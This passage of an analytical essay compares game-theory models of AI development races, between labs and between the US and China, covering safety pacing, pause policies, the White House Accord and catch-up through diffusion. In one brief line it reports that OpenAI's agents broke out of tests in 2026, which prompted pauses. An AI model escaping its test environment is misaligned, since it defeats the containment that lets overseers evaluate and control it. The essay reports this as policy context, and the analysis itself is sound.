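The common rule in the table maximizes the three laboratories' total payoff. That total excludes harm to everyone else, which would be a reason to go even slower, and the benefits of AI to customers, which would be a reason to go faster.

Laboratories in this model race rapidly only if speed helps them win the prize and they neglect the danger to others. If speed no longer affected who won, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the prize stayed but each laboratory counted all the danger from its own research, the probability would fall to 33 percent.

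For the competition with China, the last row is the most relevant. The full common rule adds 51 months, many times the current American lead of about six months. Even a 12-month limit is twice that lead, and it still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this model and treats agreements between countries in a separate paper.

### What the 69 months depend on

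Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent probability as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judges that strict safety rules could reduce the probability to about 40 percent. He treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to calculate how fast safety research must reduce the hazard. He also assumes that racing laboratories use half their compute for capability research, and makes the prize contest just strong enough for them to choose that share. From these inputs, he calculates what happens when the rules or the number of laboratories change.

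Racing has a smaller effect when the starting risk is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

In some plausible cases the fit fails, because no strength of competition makes laboratories choose to use 50 percent of their compute for research. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then concentrated in so few months that finishing early avoids a lot of it, so a laboratory would do better to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it can. The fit also fails if a year's pause leaves the risk above about 49 percent, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. With a full-speed risk that low, laboratories would use more than half their compute for research even without a prize. The median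 estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, 5 and 10 percent, are below 12 percent, though the researchers were not asked about a takeoff at full speed. Laboratories may still race when the fit fails. If Gan keeps the strength of competition fixed and shortens the takeoff period to 12 months, they use 95 percent of their compute for research.

That 95 percent and the 5 percent for safety leave nothing for customers, which is another weakness of the model. Laboratories in the model can do this because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count, but real ones need the money.

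The same assumption affects the estimate of how much extra safety compute would reduce the risk. If every laboratory had to use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5 percent, racing would still lead to a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Part of the reason is that the laboratories respond by raising capability research to 75 percent of compute and no longer serving customers. If they kept capability research at 50 percent, the same equations would give a chance of about 46 percent. Using more compute for safety would still reduce the risk far less than slowing down, but competition would undo less of the benefit.

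The 69-month figure is also based on the assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, which would make it nearly 3,000 times as large. Companies might not buy that many chips if they had almost stopped developing new models.

### Race games with people and language models

In all three models, companies calculate their best choices correctly. Experiments can test how people behave in a race, but only a very simple one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) takes a two-player version of such a race from a study by Domingos and Han. Each player runs a company and chooses between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moves the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moves it 1.5 steps. The table shows what a company earns in each round.

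| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Company plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100, but it may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the experiment.

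Even at the highest risk level, companies are strongly tempted to play unsafe. If both play safe for nine rounds, they tie and each get a payoff of 59. If one company instead plays unsafe in just one round, it finishes half a step ahead. Its risk is 90 percent divided by nine, or 10 percent, and its expected payoff is about 99.

A theoretical model of how strategies spread through a population predicts that players will always choose unsafe development when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, they should start unsafe and then copy their opponent, and at 90 percent they should start safe and then copy. But Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people's choices at 60 and 90 percent. Later unsafe choices were correlated with the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. These links are tentative because the researchers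 found them by exploring the data afterwards. If they hold up, how a race begins may affect safety as much as the level of risk does.

Pham and colleagues gave the game to seven language models and added versions with three to five players. The models had no common strategy. Even models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, their opponents and their place in the race. Adding players did not consistently make the models play less safely. Many of these choices may not have been strategic, because a model could recite the rules and still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected payoff. Describing the same game differently could also change a model's choices.

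The game leaves out the main danger in the economic models, a disaster that hits everyone. A setback ruins only the winner, while the loser keeps what it has earned. The game therefore tests how players handle a risk to themselves, but provides little evidence of whether companies would hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's pause policy

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight, which Gan describes:

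1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from developing AI quickly as it did before. Writing the four layers into law would not change this.

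The conclusion follows almost directly from his assumptions, since the accord doesn't restrict the only thing laboratories choose in his model. Real companies can also slow down because of what they discover. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its agents broke out of tests. An auditor who finds such faults earlier might cause more pauses or prevent the accidents that lead to them. Audits could also help firms trust each other to pace themselves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

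In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping would help nobody if other laboratories carried on.

In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Most of it doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. Even if they stayed at 50 percent, the probability would fall to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger would almost disappear.

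Kaplan's argument is stronger if the danger comes only from the most advanced AI, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. In that case, if one of two equally advanced companies pauses and the other continues, the most advanced AI improves just as fast as before. The argument is stronger still if the company that pauses is more careful than the one that takes the lead, but none of the three models compares careful companies with careless ones.

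The models also differ on how rivals respond when one laboratory slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect the rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that, for small changes in speed, they do so only if the prize is large compared with the value of the business that each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three laboratories, and more than 8 times with four. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up.

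Pausing only with a significant lead makes some sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader is the firm that should wait. But in the model, equally advanced firms should also pause together if they are somewhat above the safety threshold. If every company would pause only with a significant lead and none had one, no company would pause, however dangerous the technology became. A company could address this by also promising to pause whenever its closest rivals did.

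### The case for competition

If more companies mean less safety, merging them could reduce the risk. In Gan's model, going from three laboratories to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by about as much as having all three use a quarter of their compute for safety. But mergers look better in these models partly because the models omit factors that would weaken the case for them.

One omission is the possibility that companies try different approaches to safety. If three companies each have an independent 50 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control their AI before the most dangerous period, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 percent. This helps only if the successful company shares its method. Having more companies also raises the risk that something goes wrong. If each of the three has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at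 least one does so is about 14 percent.

Another omission is the power a single company would have if it owned the only advanced AI. The company could set its own prices and safety standards, and whoever controlled it, including a government, would face no rival with comparable technology. Customers who distrusted its models would have no other advanced AI to use. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Dziuda, who argues that competition makes the AI race riskier, accepts that it often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, according to UChicago Harris.

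Openness could end the race between laboratories without a merger. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Chinese laboratories could read the findings too, which would shrink the American lead.

A common speed limit would also keep the companies separate. They could still compete on price, reliability and service, since limiting capability research would free compute for customers. However, an agreement between competitors to restrict their activities may break antitrust law. Gan thinks the law can distinguish agreements on research speed or safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A limit would also need inspection, because a laboratory that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning the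 prize.

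## Game models of a race between two countries

Holding back is irrational for the United States if it is in a prisoner's dilemma with China, where racing is the better choice whatever China does, but not necessarily if it is in a stag hunt, where racing is better only if China races too. If racing is dangerous enough, a country may do better to hold back even when its rival races.

### Trading safety for speed

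*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

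A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, which is roughly Bessent's position on China.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With any more safety than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. Halving enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the leader room for safety, but reconciliation would also give it that room.

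The table gives the probability of disaster from the model's formulas. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Teams, enmity and *µ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
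| 2 teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and so do two teams that know they are close in capability.

### What rivals know about each other

In reality the better-placed team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck by making the chance of winning

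1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. A country with a lead of 0.5 wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 2 and 95 percent if *m* is 6.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the race is more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own if decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6, and safer if *m* is below that. Openness is safer at low *m* because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and when luck matters, even close rivals gain little by reducing safety.

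Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, but it may become more decisive over time. Early in the development of the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium it needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States spent heavily to develop the bomb quickly. If the route to AGI becomes clearer in the same way, the pressure to neglect safety will grow as AGI gets closer.

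The danger also grows if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as it could if both countries test dangerous systems. Each country then gets less benefit from its own precautions. If neither country knows its capability, enmity is 1, and both countries' safety counts equally, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's safety mattered.

### RAND's neutral model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), gives each country a single choice between holding back and racing. Racing means developing AGI faster by giving less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*.

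If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either of them races, both pay *c*, the expected cost of the extra danger. Racing alone therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of being first. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, minus the harm from the danger.

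| | Danger costs 5 | Danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one races | 77 for the racer, 53 for the other | 62 for the racer, 38 for the other |
| Both race | 65 each | 50 each |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues call the game in the last column a coordination game.

Racing is the best response to a racing rival in both columns because *c* is the same whether one country races or two. Once China races, America faces the danger anyway, so joining in adds no risk. If each racing country added its own danger of 20, America would get 70 − 40 = 30 by joining the race and 38 by holding back. Holding back would then be America's best choice whatever China did. Abraham and colleagues mention that a change of this kind could alter the game, and Gan's model of three laboratories already has each one add its own danger.

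Suppose being first is worth more than being second. In Abraham and colleagues' model, holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does only if it makes a country more likely to be first (*x* above 0.5). They think this is unlikely for AGI, but they note that accidents could cause a backlash that stalls the faster country. Parrack's argument that a steadier pace could prevent costly setbacks also suggests that holding back could help a country be first. In the same model, holding back also becomes the best choice if being second is worth more than being first, for example because the second country can copy AGI cheaply.

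They also let the race run over many rounds, with AGI arriving at a random point, so what countries earn before then matters too. Suppose the danger reduces the payoff by 5, so that racing alone gains a net 7 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, mutual restraint is stable as long as holding back earns at least 0.8 a year more than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, holding back has to earn at least 7 a year more. Governments that believe AGI is close will find restraint harder. If racing earns more than restraint before AGI arrives, as it might if the faster country sells better products, even the stag hunt in the table can turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

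Repetition also lets each country threaten to punish cheating by racing permanently. The threat deters cheating if AGI is probably far off, if mutual restraint leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual racing, and if each can detect cheating.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two rivals would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival does, and −*C* in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the winner takes everything. Winning causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused.

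If both make the same choice, the country that is ahead by *Δ* wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where a higher *σ* means that luck matters more. This is the curve that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with *σ* equal to 1/*m*. A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/*σ*). With *σ* at 0.1, this speed bonus multiplies the odds by 4.5, so racing raises a country's chance of beating an equal rival that pauses from 50 to 82 percent.

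Suppose the countries are equal, the winner takes everything, and *C* is 5. If one country races and the other pauses, the racer gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5) = 0.08. The country that pauses wins 18 percent of the time but also suffers any catastrophe the racer causes, so it gets 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15 × 5 = −0.43. The table gives the American payoff first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
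| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **US races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. If China pauses, America gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.08 by racing. If China races, America gets −0.43 by pausing and −0.33 by racing.

For other values of *C*, the better choice depends on weighing the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing. When the rival pauses, racing lowers a country's chance of losing by 32 percentage points and raises the risk of catastrophe by 12 points. Pausing is therefore better if a catastrophe is more than 2.6 times as bad as losing, with both compared to a safe win. When the rival races, racing lowers the chance of losing by 27 points and raises the risk of catastrophe by less than 3 points, so a catastrophe has to be almost ten times as bad as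 losing for pausing to be better.

| How bad a catastrophe is compared with losing | Game between equal countries |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.6 times as bad | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.6 to 9.9 times as bad | Stag hunt |
| More than 9.9 times as bad | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

These limits depend on how much speed a country gains for each point of risk. If racing gave the same speed bonus but carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, a catastrophe would have to be nearly eight times as bad as losing for mutual pausing to be stable. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster of this size. The surveys don't measure how much of that risk comes from racing.

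Pausing is also unrealistically attractive in this model. When both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. During a real moratorium, neither country would have superintelligence.

A lead changes the countries' best choices. Suppose America would win 73 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and *C* is still 5. America then does best to pause whatever China does, and China does best to pause in response. But if America's chance were 90 percent and a catastrophe were two to four and a half times as bad as losing, America would pause while China raced. China would have so little chance of winning if it paused too that it would accept the danger. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of the same kind of race, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower won't use a risky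 technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Roussel and colleagues believe that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite expert statements, polls of Americans and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. But the outcome in the model depends on how the two governments see the risk, and Trump called the September warnings a hoax. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

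### Racing despite expected disaster

A worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive in both of these models, but in Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether countries race. In this model, two countries decide whether to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

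Suppose AGI is worth 100, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each country 500.

- **The country that deploys first** expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30.
- **The country that waits** expects −0.2 × 500 = −100.

Each country therefore prefers to deploy first, although it expects to lose by doing so. Its expected loss from a disaster, 100, is the same whichever country deploys first, so it doesn't affect this preference. With these numbers, countries rush to deploy AGI if it is worth more than 12.5, but the first to deploy expects to gain only if AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

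The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous AGI. Suppose America thinks China might also wait, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Deploying gives America −30, while waiting gives it −100 multiplied by the chance that China deploys. America should then deploy only if that chance is above 30 percent. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the threshold rises to 65 percent, so a worse disaster does discourage racing when each country thinks the other might wait. Tan writes that his model describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other will accelerate.

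Each country has a stronger incentive to deploy first if it thinks its own AGI would be safer than the other's. If America puts the chance of success at 80 percent for its own AGI and 70 percent for China's, being first is worth an extra 50 to it (10 percent of 500). Under these beliefs, a worse disaster makes each side hurry more. Amodei's concern that a Chinese project might be less careful would strengthen America's incentive in this way, and China could reason the same way about America.

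Tan proposes two ways to remove the incentive to deploy too early. The first is to share the benefits. In the example, a country would have no such incentive if the other were sure to receive about 48 percent of them. The second is a deposit that the first country loses if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. To make that country wait until deployment was worthwhile for both countries together, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster, or 1,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still help.

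Both remedies need an authority to enforce them. A country that gained complete dominance from AGI could refuse to share, and no regulator can demand a deposit from America or China. Reliable monitoring would also help, because a country could safely wait if it knew its rival was far from AGI. But monitoring could make the final stage more dangerous, since a country that saw its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system first.

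Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed these payoffs. The Hugging Face attack is a weak test of this prediction. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, but Trump still refused to slow down.

### How the models compare

The models disagree mainly about whether one country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Conclusion |
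|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's safety level determines the risk, and the best score always wins | Hostility raises the risk, and more rivals and more information usually do too |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Luck also affects who wins | Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous mainly when small leads are decisive |
| Abraham and colleagues | One racing country creates as much danger as two | Either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt |
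| Roussel and colleagues | Only the winner's choice matters, and pausing removes all risk | Each country chooses to pause if a catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing |
| Tan | The rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI anyway | Both race however bad the disaster would be |

The evidence doesn't settle which assumption is right. As with companies, the answer depends on whether the danger comes only from the most advanced AI or from any careless developer.

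### Two governments, one finish line and one view of the risk

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but American companies decided on the pauses of 2026 themselves. Competition among companies could keep America racing even if its government wanted to hold back. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents also face elections every four years, so they may put their own short-term gain ahead of what is best for the country.

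All five models have a single winner. Bauschard and Ding doubt that the real competition has a finish line, and without one, being first is worth less. If the gap between first and second in the RAND example shrank from 60 to 20, a country would gain 4 instead of 12 by racing alone, and the prisoner's dilemma in the first column would become a stag hunt. But the country that lost might still build its own superintelligence, and then the winner's caution would not protect the world for long.

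The two countries may also disagree about the size of the risk. Suppose America puts the harm from the danger at 20 and China puts it at 5. China then thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever America does. America would prefer that both hold back, but it does best to race if China races, so one government with this belief is enough to cause a race.

### Whether China is racing

America's best choice depends on China's intentions in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Analysts disagree about those intentions. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating AGI race "powerful, yet misleading" and argues that China's strategy puts long-term development goals first. Kyle Chan made a similar argument to Congress. China's official "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy fits this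 view.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that China is pursuing both aims. In its account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as saying that AGI is a certainty and artificial superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Alibaba has also announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues.

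This is good evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the government, because state computing centres can serve factories as well as AGI research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions among Chinese developers, who mostly compete on other things and talk less about AGI. It also reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, about 12 times Alibaba's figure. Chinese companies may struggle to match that because many have trouble making a profit, according to MERICS's *China's next five-year bet*.

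A few Chinese companies probably want to build superintelligence, while the government mainly wants AI in wide use. That could change, and China might reach AGI without setting out to. Its laboratories are about six months behind American ones, so American progress also brings them closer to AGI.

### How belief in a race can create one

In a stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, confirming the rival's expectation that it would. The Wire China notes that many in Washington worry about losing the AGI race, and that a zero-sum view of AI competition with China is central to the Trump administration's rhetoric. Commissions and think tanks have urged the government to start an AGI "Manhattan Project". If Chinese leaders take such proposals seriously, they have more reason to start their own.

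In these models, whether America should race depends on how likely it thinks China is to race. In the payoff table for a moratorium, racing when China would have paused lowers America's payoff by 0.42, while pausing when China races lowers it by about 0.11. America should therefore pause unless it thinks China is at least 80 percent likely to race. In the RAND stag hunt, America loses more by holding back alone than by racing when China would have held back, so the threshold is 40 percent.

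The United States made this kind of mistake in the late 1950s, when its Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about production, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

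Governments can also underestimate a rival. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority because it misjudged Soviet progress, and was surprised when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. If China secretly began a crash programme to build AGI, the US government might notice too late if it had stopped believing there was a race.

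## What happens if only the United States slows down

Amodei warns that the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows. If the lead is six months, a seven-month halt would lose it, provided China keeps advancing at its present speed. But China might slow down too, because its companies would have less to copy from the United States.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into two parts:

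follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap.

The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower. Each month the follower closes a fraction *δ* of the gap through diffusion, which covers everything it learns from the leader. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows and stops when the follower catches up.

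Suppose the leader gains 1 point of capability a month. The follower is 6 points behind and keeps pace, gaining 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then the leader halts. For simplicity, the table assumes that the follower's own research continues to add 0.2 points a month.

| Months since the halt | Gap | Follower's speed, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
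| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. If it gained 0.8 points from its own research and 0.2 from diffusion, it would need less than seven months. If it learned nothing from the leader, it would need six months, the figure that simple subtraction gives.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research accelerates, but the result is the same. A follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion catches a halted leader in 12 months. Nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan calculated it as the share needed to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

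In Gan's model, the follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Under his square-root rule, a country with one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute would reach that speed, and China has considerably more compute than that. The table applies his assumptions to published estimates of the ratio between the two countries' compute. The last column shows the share of its compute the leader must use for capability research to be sure of staying ahead. Both countries are assumed to use compute equally well and to start with half of it in research.

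| Leader's compute advantage | Time to catch a halted leader | Research share that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 58 to 1, implied by Gan's example | 12 months | 0.9% |
| 16 to 1, leading companies (IFP) | about 9.5 months | 3% |
| 9 to 1, whole countries (Parrack) | about 8.5 months | 6% |
| 3.5 to 1, one leading company against another (Parrack) | about 7 months | 14% |

ChinaTalk's estimates support a similar range. They put the Chinese lag at 6 to 7 months now, and at 13 to 14 months without American advances to follow. After an American halt, Chinese companies would catch up in 6 to 7 months if they kept the whole benefit of those advances, and in 13 to 14 months if the benefit had disappeared by the time they caught up. A year is possible, but it is near the favourable end of the range for the United States, so I would plan on eight or nine months.

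### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that merely slows down may never lose its lead. If the leader in the points example drops to half speed, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.25 and then stays there. By that point diffusion has fallen to 0.3 points a month, so the follower is moving at the same half speed as the leader.

Measured in months, the lead falls only from 6 to 4.5, because the leader now takes twice as long to gain each point. This understates the loss. If the leader later had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in about 7 months instead of 12.

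The lead can also recover. If the leader halts for six months and then returns to full speed, the gap grows from 1.9 points to about 5.2 within a year, because the leader still does more research of its own. This weakens the objection that time spent on safety now reduces the time available for it later, but only if the critical period is at least a year away. The recovery also depends on the follower having caught up through diffusion, because a follower that matched the leader through its own research would keep the ground it gained.

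If the leader advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. Gan found that the best rule for three American laboratories with no foreign rival was to devote 0.06 percent of compute to capability research. If there is a foreign follower, it takes the lead under that rule after about 14 months.

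The 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose is safe in every row of the table, but only narrowly in the last. Which row applies depends on whether American companies share what they learn. If they don't, the best single company's advantage matters more than the national total.

### Limits on research and delays before release

ChinaTalk's analysis of December 2026 compares two ways America might slow down on its own. It uses the term "drafting" rather than "distillation", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. Distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, is only one form of drafting. Others include theft and the use of published ideas. Chinese companies can also adopt efficiency improvements that American ones have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less.

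In the first scenario, the government limits how much compute companies use for research or how far they automate that research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it, because a company loses ground much more slowly than it gives up compute and because China is short of chips.

In the second case, companies hold finished models back longer for safety tests. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it. If drafting, or learning from released American models, speeds China up by about six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. The visible gap could still shrink for a while, because Chinese companies would keep releasing models while the best American ones remained unreleased. Anyone judging the race by released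 models might then conclude that the policy had failed.

ChinaTalk points out that nobody knows what form pacing would take and that every version has drawbacks. Its estimate of China's dependence also changes with time. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' reasoning from customers, and OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering that reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But customers who use a model to write software can still see the code and most of the steps the model takes. China appears to have relied on American models most for this kind of work, which is also where it is closest to America. Software work also matters most for automating AI research.

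Events in November 2026 support the claim that Chinese companies depend on American ones. Zhipu missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that anti-distillation measures soon slow the later training that improves existing models, while limits on compute slow the large early training runs that new flagship models need.

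These reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress. Zhipu also released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. If that is true, Zhipu's own research is still advancing.

The safeguards would give the United States more time if it slowed down alone, but they would also reduce how much its slowdown holds China back. A follower that can't copy gains less from the leader's progress, so it loses less when the leader slows down. In Gan's model the net effect still favours the leader, and halving diffusion lengthens the time to catch a halted leader from 12 months to about 15. IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. By the same equations,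 removing that compute would add a little under a month to the catch-up time.

### Proposals for pacing alone

The AI Futures Project, which would prefer an international agreement, describes four rules the US government could impose without one.

- **A temporary halt.** Companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- **Compute minimums.** At least 70 percent of compute goes to customers and 25 percent to safety research that companies publish, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
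- **A ban on recent models in AI research.** Companies may use only models that are, for example, nine months old.
- **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it at, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The project thinks the risk ceiling would be the best of these if assessors did it well, but the hardest to get right and the easiest for a government to abuse. It is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. If China were about to become dominant, America could speed up again.

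Parrack would cap the compute that companies use for research but let them keep selling AI. He relies more on America's advantage in chips than on its lead in months, because a slowdown uses up only the lead. With nine times China's compute, the United States could match the compute China spends on research and still have most of its own left. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute as China for everything else (8.5 ÷ 0.5), including AI workers for the economy and the military.

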